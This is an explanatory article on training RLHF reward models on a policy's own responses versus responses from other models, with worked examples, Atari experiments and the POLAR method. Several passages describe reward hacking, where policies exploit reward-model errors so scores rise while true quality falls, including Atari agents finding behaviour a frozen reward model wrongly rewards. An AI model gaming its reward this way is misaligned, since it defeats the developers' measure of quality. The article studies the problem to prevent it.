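# Training reward models on the policy's own responses or on other models' responses

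## How a reward model is trained and where its responses come from

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that estimates how much people would like the response. AI developers use reward models to train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, which is the reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions.

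Developers train the reward model on comparisons. They show people, or an AI judge, two responses to the same prompt, record the preferred one, and fit the reward model to thousands of these choices. The responses can be policy-matched, meaning sampled from the policy or a recent version of it, or foreign, meaning written by models from other families. Matched responses need new labels whenever the policy changes, while anyone can download large sets of foreign pairs. Li and Khashabi (2025) point out in *SIMPLEMIX* that studies disagree on which source trains better language models.

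### From prompts to a trained policy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using a sequence of steps that developers still broadly follow. They first fine-tuned a pretrained language model on human-written summaries and built the later steps on that model.

Next they collected comparisons. A language model picks each word partly at random, so it can write different responses to the same prompt. For each post, the team gathered summaries from several sources and paired them. Hired labellers then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary in each pair was better. Most pairs went to a single labeller, but when labellers judged the same pair, they agreed 72% of the time, so the labels were quite noisy.

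To build the reward model, the team took the fine-tuned language model and added a final layer that outputs one number. Turning choices between two responses into scores for single responses requires an assumption, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a score $r(x,y)$, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

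$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Training then minimises, on average over all labelled pairs, the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 1.2 and response B a score of 0.4. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is $\sigma(1.2 - 0.4) = \sigma(0.8)$, or about 69%. If the labeller chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.69$, about 0.37, and the gradient on the score difference has size 0.31. If the labeller chose B, the loss is $-\log 0.31$, about 1.17, and the gradient has size 0.69, so the correction is larger.

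The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss, so a score of 1.2 means nothing on its own. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss also does not directly constrain scores for kinds of text that are absent from the pairs, which is why the source of the responses could matter.

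In the last step the policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, writes responses to prompts, and an algorithm named proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changes it in small steps to raise

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ and $\pi_0(y \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting model write response $y$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A response that is 55 times as likely under the current policy as under the starting model has a log ratio of about 4, so its penalty is 0.2 points at the $\beta$ of 0.05 that Stiennon and colleagues used. The average of the log ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the standard measure of how far a policy has moved. The KL divergence of their final policies from the starting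 model was 18 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) at 1.3 billion parameters and 14 nats at 6.7 billion. A response with a log ratio of 14 is about 1.2 million times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model.

Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering and to keep its outputs close to the text they had trained the reward model on. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later found that the penalty worked much like stopping training early. It gave no measurable gain in true quality at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

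### Degrees of match

Responses can match a policy more or less closely. The closest match is a pair of responses that developers sample from the current checkpoint, the latest saved version of the policy. Responses from an earlier checkpoint match less well because every training step since then has changed the policy's responses, which is called drift. Responses from the starting model match even less well. The most distant source is usually another model family, which has different pretraining and tends to produce responses of different length and formatting.

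*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the standard recipe, in which both responses in every pair come from the model that reinforcement learning starts from. The reward model's training responses therefore have the same distribution as the policy's responses at the first update, and the two distributions diverge as the policy changes.

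Stiennon and colleagues had, by their own account, no systematic plan for which policies to sample from, and they trained each new reward model on all the labels they had so far. The first used 10,790 comparisons, half between a human-written summary and one from their earliest supervised model, and half between two summaries from that model. The third used 47,145. The batches they list add up to only 2,599 comparisons (5.5%) that included a summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. They then trained several policies against this third reward model starting from a newer supervised model, whose summaries weren't in the data. Although one team collected all the data for its own project, most of the text came from models at least a version behind the policies being trained. The human-written summaries came from neither the policy nor another model.

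UltraFeedback, a public dataset common in academic work, contains several rated responses per prompt from a pool of different models. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains how to turn such ratings into pairs by matching the highest-rated response with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. The two responses in a pair can therefore come from different models, neither of which is the policy.

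Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website now named Arena, also mostly compare responses from models other than the developer's policy. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models picked at random, and votes for one. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, drew 16,038 such votes by 6,120 people, covering 20 models sampled at equal frequency. Even if a developer's policy were among the 20, it would appear in only about a tenth of the pairs, each time alongside another model's response.

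The same dataset can match one policy more closely than another. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) trained a Llama policy and a Mistral policy on Magpie-Air, a dataset whose responses come from a third model, a stronger Llama than the one being trained. The responses come from the Llama policy's own model family but not from the Mistral policy's.

### Conflicting uses of "on-policy"

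Much of the literature uses the terms "on-policy" and "off-policy" to discuss the match between a reward model's training responses and the policy's own. These terms can be confusing, partly because in reinforcement learning with PPO, the reward model always scores responses that the policy has just written. A paper can therefore truthfully describe its training as on-policy even if its reward model's training data included no responses from that policy. Projects differ in the data they use to train the reward model.

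Authors also define "on-policy" differently. In the strict reinforcement learning sense, the data for an update come from the latest version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for data from the current family of models. Li and Khashabi count samples from both the starting model and the current one as on-policy, and acknowledge in a footnote that reinforcement learning researchers would not count the starting model's samples. Matrenok and colleagues, by contrast, use "off-policy" for responses from the untrained starting model and "offline" for responses from people or a stronger model.

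| Who wrote the response | Strict sense | Lambert | Li and Khashabi | Matrenok and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current checkpoint | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy | on-policy |
| Earlier checkpoint | off-policy | on-policy | on-policy | off-policy |
| Starting model | off-policy | on-policy | on-policy | off-policy |
| Another family | off-policy | off-policy | off-policy | offline |

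Matrenok and colleagues use "off-policy data" in the opposite sense to Li and Khashabi, so their results about it are not directly comparable. Both groups study methods that can learn from stored responses. Li and Khashabi use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model, so their findings apply to reward models only indirectly.

### How researchers measure success

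The easiest measure to compute is accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model scores the preferred response higher. Guessing gives 50%. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference between scores, so in the worked example above, scores of 0.41 and 0.40 would count as much as 1.2 and 0.4. It also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers hold out. When Stiennon and colleagues compared their own judgments, they agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, which matched a supervised model's summary against a human-written one. They agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were two summaries from a single policy after reinforcement learning. A reward model with 65% accuracy may therefore be doing nearly as well as human agreement allows on the hard pairs, but poorly on the easy ones.

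Best-of-N sampling comes closer to actual use. Researchers sample N responses from one model, keep the response with the highest reward, and judge the one they kept. Frick and colleagues did this for 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, on tasks such as coding and mathematics where a program can check the answer, and plotted the average correctness of the chosen response as N grew. Where nothing can check the answer automatically, people or an AI judge compare the chosen response with one from a fixed opponent, which gives a best-of-N win rate. The method needs no training of the policy, and its KL divergence from the sampled model has an exact formula,

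$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

which comes to 1.2 nats at N = 8 and 5.2 at N = 512. That is well short of the 14 and 18 nats that Stiennon and colleagues reached with PPO. Gao and colleagues caution, however, that the two methods spend KL divergence very differently, so the number is a poor guide to how hard each one has pushed against the reward model.

The most direct test is to train a policy against the reward model and then measure the policy's win rate. Frick and colleagues call this the gold standard but prohibitively expensive. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy of Stiennon and colleagues took about 320 GPU-days. A win rate depends on the opponent and the judge. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred the policy's summary to the human-written reference, which was 61% of the time for their smaller policy. Length can inflate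 the win rate because trained policies tend to write more, and controlling for length lowered the result by about 5 points. Li and Khashabi therefore report a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges each answer against one from GPT-4 Turbo.

The likelihood of a response under the policy is the product of the probabilities that the policy assigns to each successive token, or word fragment. It measures how well the response matches what the policy tends to write, not how good the response is. Ackermann and colleagues multiply the likelihoods of both responses in a pair under the current policy, then divide by the same product under the starting model. If the current policy is four times as likely as the starting model to write one response and half as likely to write the other, the ratio is 2. A ratio far below 1 means that the current policy is much less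 likely than the starting model to write the pair. Computing the ratio requires the probabilities of the model that wrote the responses, which a developer has for its own starting model but seldom for another company's model.

### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

A reward model only approximates people's judgment, and a policy that trains against it long enough will exploit its errors. The score then keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which researchers call overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues observed this early on in models trained to write summaries. Labellers liked the summaries better after light optimisation, but with further optimisation quality fell below what the reward model predicted, until its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences.

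Tracing that curve with human labels costs a great deal, because each point on it needs many fresh judgments. Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold reward model, and defined its scores as the truth. They sampled pairs of responses from the policy and had the gold model label them, always in favour of the response with the higher gold score, until they had 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they held out for testing. On the rest they trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-N, and read off both scores along the way. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

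$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that they fitted separately for each method, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the penalty strength above. For best-of-N the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and everything past that point is overoptimisation. They fitted the best-of-N curve on values of N up to 1,000 and it then correctly predicted a run at 60,000.

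Part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores is noise. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the noise has a third of the gold score's variance, each extra point of proxy score corresponds on average to three quarters of a point of gold score. Gao and colleagues observe that such noise would slow the gains but never reverse them, so the fall they measured in the gold score must have another cause. Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to drift, in which the policy comes to write text unlike the text in the reward model's training pairs.

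The gold set-up is still used. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The set-up makes controlled comparisons affordable but less realistic. A gold model that always favours the response it scores higher is consistent, whereas human labellers disagree on more than a quarter of pairs. A large reward model is also not necessarily a good judge. Li and Khashabi labelled their pairs with version 0.2 of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, then the best reward model on a leading benchmark. Frick and colleagues tested a model of the same name, with no version number, on tasks with checkable answers, and it chose the correct response over an incorrect one in 56% of pairs.

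## The case for training on the policy's own responses

Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to drift, and they give the most careful argument for training on the policy's own responses. A developer fits the reward model to one set of responses and then uses it to score another. If the model cannot reproduce human preferences exactly, the parameters that best fit the first set are generally not the ones that best fit the second. Collecting more labels of the same kind does not fix this, and reinforcement learning then trains the policy on inaccurate rewards.

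### The distribution-shift argument

During reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the policy's current responses, so each update depends on how accurately it scores them. Its errors on other text do no direct harm.

The argument also assumes that the reward model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters matches human judgement exactly. Taken literally, the assumption is safe, since a network that outputs one number is unlikely to capture everything that influences thousands of labellers' judgements. The Bradley-Terry formula also rules out circular preferences, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

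A misspecified reward model will be wrong on some responses. Training minimizes the average loss over pairs, so the best fit has small errors on common kinds of response and larger errors on rare ones. If the mix of responses changes, so does the best fit.

Let $\pi_0$ be the starting model, which writes the training responses in the standard recipe, and let $\pi$ be the current policy. Write $L^{\pi}(\theta)$ for the average reward model loss, with parameters $\theta$, on labelled pairs of responses from $\pi$. Define

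$$\theta^{\circ} = \arg\min_{\theta} L^{\pi_0}(\theta), \qquad \theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} L^{\pi}(\theta).$$

So $\theta^{\circ}$ is the best possible fit to the starting model's responses and $\theta^{*}$ is the best possible fit to the current policy's. Both assume unlimited labels. Then

$$L^{\pi}(\theta^{\circ}) \ge L^{\pi}(\theta^{*}).$$

Both sides measure the loss on the current policy's responses. The left side uses the parameters that developers obtain, and the right side uses the parameters they want. The two sides are equal when $\pi = \pi_0$, which is typically true only at the first update.

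The inequality follows almost directly from the definition of $\theta^{*}$ as the setting with the lowest loss on those responses. The size of the gap depends on how badly misspecified the reward model is. Ackermann and colleagues derive an upper bound on the gap whose terms do not shrink as the dataset grows. They conclude only that the gap may persist, since an upper bound cannot show that it must.

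Wrong scores then lead to wrong updates, and even unlimited reinforcement learning may not reach the best policy, because the policy that is best under $\theta^{\circ}$ is generally not the best under $\theta^{*}$. Small errors can also have large effects. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability under the starting model by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. At a $\beta$ of 0.05, overrating a response by 0.2 points makes it about 55 times too likely relative to correctly scored responses.

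Ackermann and colleagues' argument is about drift away from the starting model, but it also applies to training responses from any source other than the policy. When the responses come from another model, the two sides of the inequality are usually not equal at any update. The inequality does not show, however, that another model's responses are worse than the policy's own older responses, because the other model could happen to write more like the late policy than the starting model does.

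### A worked example

Suppose that the quality of a response depends on a single number $x$, such as its length in hundreds of words. True quality is $4x - x^2$, which peaks at $x = 2$, so very short and very long answers are both poor. The reward model is linear, $r = wx$, so it can represent only "more is better" or "less is better". The other models write responses with $x = 0, 1, 2$, and the policy writes responses with $x = 2, 3, 4$.

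If labellers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, they prefer $x = 1$ to $x = 0$ 95% of the time, $x = 2$ to $x = 1$ 73% of the time, and $x = 2$ to $x = 0$ 98% of the time. With unlimited labels spread equally over these three pairs, the loss is lowest at $w \approx 1.76$. On the policy's pairs the smaller $x$ usually wins, and because quality is symmetric around $x = 2$, the loss is lowest at $w \approx -1.76$.

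| $x$ | True quality | Score after training on foreign pairs | Score after training on the policy's pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.76 | −1.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.51 | −3.51 |
| 3 | 3 | 5.27 | −5.27 |
| 4 | 0 | 7.03 | −7.03 |

The model that learned from foreign pairs ranks all three of those pairs correctly, with an average loss of 0.32, but ranks all three of the policy's pairs wrongly, with a loss of 2.25. That is much worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving every response the same score. The matched model's loss on the policy's pairs is 0.32, so the inequality becomes $2.25 \ge 0.32$.

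*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this difference in prediction quality between the training responses and the optimised policy's responses the reward-model generalisation gap. A developer who tested only on held-out foreign pairs would miss this gap, while reinforcement learning would push the policy towards larger $x$. At $x = 5$, the score is 8.78 but the true quality is −5.

The matched model has the opposite weakness. It ranks the policy's current pairs correctly, but it would rank every pair wrongly if the policy moved back to $x = 0, 1, 2$. Training the policy against this model would cause that move, because a negative $w$ always rewards a smaller $x$. The policy would improve until it reached $x = 2$ and then get worse, unless the developer collected new pairs in time.

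Response length does drift in practice. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, cite an analysis in which PPO raised average output length from 278 characters to 637 (they give the second figure in tokens, which looks like a slip). They argue that such shifts make a fixed reward model inaccurate.

Ackermann and colleagues ran a richer simulation, in which the policy picks a point in a square and the true reward is a bumpy surface. Their reward model was a neural network with one hidden layer of four units, too small to represent the surface. It was accurate on the initial policy's choices but quickly became less accurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then declined. Reweighting the old pairs to resemble the new policy's choices repaired much of the damage.

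### What if the reward model is flexible enough?

In the example, a quadratic reward model, $r = ax + bx^2$, avoids the problem. Unlimited labels on other models' responses determine the quality gaps between $x = 0$, $1$ and $2$, and only $a = 4$ and $b = -1$ match those gaps. The model then ranks the policy's pairs correctly without being trained on any of them.

Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, prove a related result for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit anything from straight lines to very flexible curves. If the model can represent the true function and the training inputs cover the test inputs, ordinary training converges to the true function. If the model cannot represent it, training converges to the best approximation for the training inputs, which can differ from the best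 one for the test inputs even when the model is very flexible. Their main setting is regression, not comparisons of text, but they note that extra capacity brings a model closer to the first case, so larger reward models should be less affected by the shift between training and test inputs.

Flexibility alone is not enough, though. Add a cubic term to the reward model, so that

$$r = 4x - x^2 + k\,x(x-1)(x-2).$$

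The new term is zero at $x = 0$, $1$ and $2$, so every value of $k$ fits the foreign pairs equally well. It adds $6k$ to the score at $x = 3$ and $24k$ at $x = 4$, and for any $k$ above 1/6 the model ranks all three of the policy's pairs wrongly. More foreign labels can't rule out these values of $k$. A real network may or may not extrapolate sensibly beyond the labeled responses, depending on its architecture and training.

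*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), a DeepMind research agenda, states that with infinite data "from the right distribution" and enough model capacity, one can learn the correct reward function, in the extreme case with a lookup table. Such a table would have no entries for responses missing from the data.

### What if the foreign data already cover the policy's responses?

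A large pool of models may write most of the responses that a policy would. In the example, suppose that the foreign responses run from $x = 0$ to $x = 4$ and all pairs are equally common. The quadratic and cubic models now both learn the true curve, but the linear model gives every response the same score, because pairs that favour a larger $x$ cancel those that favour a smaller one and $w = 0$. Its loss on the policy's pairs is 0.69, against 0.32 for the matched linear model. Foreign data therefore do no lasting harm only if the reward model is flexible enough and the data cover the policy's responses.

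Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, measure coverage by $C$, the largest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the model that wrote the data. They prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the training distribution. The proof assumes that the starting model writes the data and that $C$ covers all policies within a certain KL divergence of it. If the reward model is flexible enough, $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero as labels accumulate, and so does the bound for any finite $C$. If the reward model is misspecified, $\varepsilon$ levels off above zero and the bound stays proportional to $C$. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 and a $C$ of 100, for example,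 the bound is 10 times the constant, which may exceed the whole range of the reward and so guarantee nothing.

A small KL divergence does not ensure a small $C$. Song and colleagues point out that the ratio can grow exponentially even when the divergence stays bounded. For instance, a policy could write a response 10% of the time when the starting model would write it about once in 220,000 attempts, and the KL divergence could still be below 1 nat. So the KL penalty protects less well than the average divergence suggests. But the bound describes the worst case, and real policies may do much better.

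The experimental evidence is mixed. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language model judge that scored the changing answers of a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, during training. The judge had not seen this policy during calibration. Over 100 training steps, the average reward it gave stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, and there was no reward hacking. The judge may have transferred so well because the questions had an answer key, and what makes an answer correct does not depend on which model wrote it. Transfer could be harder for preferences about style or helpfulness.

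*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) offers evidence for training on the policy's own responses. It compares reward models trained on responses from a weaker Llama model, a stronger Qwen model, and the policy itself, Qwen3-1.7B. All three improved on held-out data from the source they were trained on, but the two trained on other models' responses did not improve the policy's results on the task. The paper suggests that these two may have generalised poorly to unfamiliar responses, but does not establish this.

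### Spending labels on the right distinctions

Matched data also have an advantage when labels are scarce, even if the reward model would learn everything from foreign data with enough labels. In the quadratic model, suppose the developer buys 100 labels on each of the three foreign pairs. By the usual large-sample approximation, chance errors in the labels would lead the model to score $x = 3$ above $x = 2$ roughly one time in twenty. With 100 labels comparing $x = 2$ and $x = 3$ directly, the majority would almost never favour the wrong response. The foreign labels cost three times as much and still give a less reliable ranking, because the model has to extrapolate from them.

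Pairs of other models' responses can also be too easy to judge. When a strong model's response is compared with a weak model's, labellers may agree almost every time, so each label gives little information about the size of the quality gap. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that information is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that labellers prefer the better response. This is 0.25 for an even pair and about 0.02 when $p$ is 98%. The reward model has to make closer comparisons during policy training, because the policy's update depends on which of its own, often similar, responses scores higher.

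However, close pairs are hard to label, as Stiennon and colleagues found with pairs of summaries from a single trained policy. If labellers prefer the better response only 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 labels to identify it correctly 95% of the time. A reward model pools labels across many prompts, so no single pair needs that many, but the labels most relevant to the policy's choices are also among the noisiest.

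### Early evidence from Atari games

Researchers were updating reward models as the policy changed before they applied the idea to chatbots. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine video games without access to the score. The reward model learned from comparisons between clips of play about 1.7 seconds long. In the fullest version, it received 6,800 labels, 500 before the main training and the rest during it, so new labels covered the agent's latest behaviour. In most experiments, a program supplied the labels by choosing the clip with the higher true score.

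The team then took the reward model from the best run of each game, froze it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model had trained alongside them, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. One of the plots, which Leike and colleagues reproduce in their research agenda, shows the frozen model's reward keep rising while the actual game score plummets, because the agent has found behaviour that the model wrongly rewards.

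When the reward model trained alongside the agent, exploits sometimes appeared too, and the score dropped for a while. But once the agent used an exploit often, it showed up in the clips, and the labels could correct the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the feedback.

The experiment shows that a reward model can do well with one agent and fail with another, even when the game and the method stay the same. A program labelled the clips using the true score, so human error cannot explain the failure. The experiment is less direct evidence against using other models' data, because the frozen reward model had learned from an earlier agent of the same design. That makes it closer to a test of using a policy's own outdated data. The new agent also received no further labels, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of labelling the agent's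 own behaviour from the benefit of collecting more labels of any kind. Only three of the nine games showed a large drop.

Leike and colleagues recommended collecting feedback while the agent trains, but they also wanted reward models that are accurate off-policy, meaning on states the agent has never visited. Such a model could steer the agent towards good behaviour it has not yet tried and away from bad behaviour before it happens. Feedback on the agent's own actions comes only after the agent has taken them. The matched linear model in the worked example has this limitation, since its training pairs contain no evidence that $x = 1$ is worse than $x = 2$.

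They knew of no principled solution. They suggested detecting unfamiliar inputs and deferring to a person, or widening the training distribution to include all relevant cases. They also proposed that people could give feedback on hypothetical situations, perhaps in ordinary language, because realistic examples of states the agent has never visited would be hard to generate. Such examples are easier to get for a language model, because other models have already written responses that the policy has not.

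## The case for training on responses from many other models

The argument for matched data holds only if the policy's own responses contain the distinctions the reward model needs to learn, and they may not. A single model tends to answer a prompt in similar ways each time, and reinforcement learning then moves it towards responses it rarely wrote at the start. Responses from many models vary more, and a developer can keep using a reward model trained on them when the policy changes.

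### Thin coverage from a single policy

Besides being noisy, labels on two nearly identical responses say little about what makes a response good. Take the linear reward model $r = wx$ from the last section, and suppose now that the linear form is right and the true $w$ is 1. The information that one label gives about $w$ is

$$I(w) = p(1-p)(x_A - x_B)^2,$$

where $p$ is the probability that labellers prefer the better response. If two responses from one policy differ by 0.1 in $x$, $p$ is 52.5% and the information is 0.0025. If two responses from different models differ by 2, $p$ is 88% and the information is 0.42, so one such label is worth about 168 of the others. The value peaks at a difference of about 2.4 and then falls, as pairs become too easy to judge.

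This calculation assumes that the reward model has the right form. If it doesn't, widely spaced pairs can teach it a trend that doesn't hold among the policy's own responses, as in the last section's worked example.

Using many models also improves coverage, which lowers Song and colleagues' ratio $C$. In the last section's example, the policy writes a response 10% of the time and the starting model almost never does, so the ratio is 22,000. If one model in a pool of 20 writes that response 5% of the time, the pool writes it at least 0.25% of the time, and the ratio drops to 40 or less. Song and colleagues' bound assumes data from the starting model, so this is an analogy, but it shows why adding one well-chosen model can help more than adding many samples from the starting model.

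Training can move a policy far from its starting model. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites a training run at Anthropic in which responses were, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times as likely under the trained policy as under the starting model. The starting model would practically never write such a response, even in the largest number of samples one could feasibly draw.

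Other models may already write the kinds of responses that the policy will produce later in training. In the worked example, training against the matched reward model moved the policy down into the range that the foreign pairs had covered from the beginning. If training makes a policy's answers more like those of a stronger model, a developer who has labelled the stronger model's answers has already labelled responses like some of the policy's future ones.

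This fails when the policy finds an exploit, because a policy that trains hard against a reward model can end up writing text that no other model writes. In the Atari experiments, labellers saw the exploits only after the agent had begun to use them. Dong and colleagues similarly conclude from the figure of $e^{25}$ that a fixed dataset is unlikely to be enough, whichever model wrote it, so they sample new responses from the policy as it trains.

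### Errors that matched data can leave in place

Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) warn in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a reward model and a policy that learn from each other's output can compound each other's errors.

Suppose the ideal policy would write a certain kind of response 10% of the time, with a KL penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.05. If the reward model overrates that kind by 0.2 points, a fully trained policy writes it about 86% of the time. Most responses in the next batch of matched pairs are then of this kind, so labellers can correct the score. If the reward model underrates it by 0.2 points, the policy writes it about 0.2% of the time, and a batch of 1,000 matched pairs contains it about four times. That error can survive repeated refreshes, so the policy may never learn to write a good kind of answer.

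Responses from other models break this loop, because the reward model's mistake does not affect how often those models write the underrated answer. Keeping old pairs, as Stiennon and colleagues did, also helps, but only if some earlier version of the policy wrote the answer often enough.

### One reward model for many policies

A reward model trained on a policy's own responses fits that policy at one stage of training. A developer with several policies would need to buy labels for each, whereas one reward model trained on many models' responses might serve them all.

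The cleanest test of this idea would train a new policy separately against two reward models that differ only in whether their training responses came from that policy. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* made roughly this comparison, and only the matched reward model, the one trained on the policy's own responses, improved the policy. The projects described below did not include a matched reward model, so they can show that training on other models' responses helps, but not that it works as well as a matched reward model would.

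Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the widest test of reuse in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. They used each of five existing reward models to train the same four policies with PPO, then scored the trained policies on 20 benchmarks. The average score rose by up to 4 points in 18 of the 20 pairings of reward model and policy, did not change in one and fell by 0.2 points in the other.

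The averages obscure consistent losses on coding. Scores rose in all 20 combinations on open-ended tasks such as AlpacaEval, but fell in 15 on coding. The largest drop came with InternLM2-Reward, a 20-billion-parameter reward model, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's coding score from 70.7 to 58.6. Training the reward models on the policy's own responses might have prevented such losses, or the reward models might judge code badly regardless of which model wrote it.

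WorldPM was the best of the five for every policy. Its developers trained it on 15 million pairs from public forums and then on 100,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. This suggests that broad training data helps, but WorldPM was also by far the largest, at 72 billion parameters, and the comparison doesn't show whether its data or its size explains the result.

### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou and colleagues' own method, POLAR, takes the idea of a large pool further. Before training on any human preferences, the reward model learns to recognise whether two pieces of text came from the same model.

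The training data start with the opening of a passage, $p$. One model writes two continuations, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and a different model writes a third, $B_1$. The reward model takes $A_1$ as a reference and scores the other two against it, and training minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(p, A_1, A_2) - r(p, A_1, B_1)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, with the same-model continuation in place of the preferred response. Nobody has to label anything, since the developers know which model wrote each continuation.

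The link to rewards comes from the last section's formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Turning it round gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \text{a constant for each prompt},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy. So a reward amounts to a measure of how much more typical a response is of the target policy than of the starting one. A network that can tell policies apart has, on this view, learned a general skill that a few human labels can point in the right direction.

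The pool had 184 models: 53 public base models, 53 chat models and 78 checkpoints from the training of one further base model. They generated 3.6 trillion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR. Human annotators then ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts to teach POLAR what people prefer. This second stage raised the smaller, 1.8-billion-parameter version's average accuracy on held-out human preferences from 66% to 74%.

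During reinforcement learning, POLAR scores each of the policy's responses against a reference answer from a strong model, such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. Dou and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and trained InternLM3-8B-Instruct against each version. The table shows the trained model's average score over the 20 benchmarks.

| Reward model used to train the policy | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
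|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 56.5 | 56.5 |
| Human rankings only | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings, reference answers and pre-training on the pool | 62.6 | 63.2 |

Pre-training on the pool accounts for about half of the smaller model's total gain and a little over a third of the larger one's. This is the best evidence here that text from many models improves a reward model, because the human rankings and the references stayed the same.

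POLAR's results are weaker evidence about new policies. Three of the four policies that Dou and colleagues trained, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were members of the pool. The fourth, InternLM3-8B-Instruct, was not, but the 78 checkpoints came from the InternLM3-8B base model. POLAR's training data was therefore broad but also included text from the policies or closely related models. Pre-training the larger version also took about 160,000 GPU-hours, which is worthwhile only if many projects use the resulting model.

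### Transfer to agents and to models that read images

Two smaller projects used a reward model on policies that had written none of its training data. In *AgentRM*, Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) studied language model agents, which take a series of actions to complete tasks such as web shopping or simulated household chores. They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on examples from three kinds of task and let it explore many sequences of actions. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict, from each intermediate state, how well the task would turn out. The labels came from the task environments, not from people.

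The team then applied this reward model to five other agents on nine kinds of task, six of which were absent from its training data. Each agent made five attempts at each task, and the reward model chose one. All five agents had higher average scores than when they made a single attempt and always picked the most likely next word. The gain was 12.6 points for LLaMA-3-70B and 2.9 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, the smallest agent.

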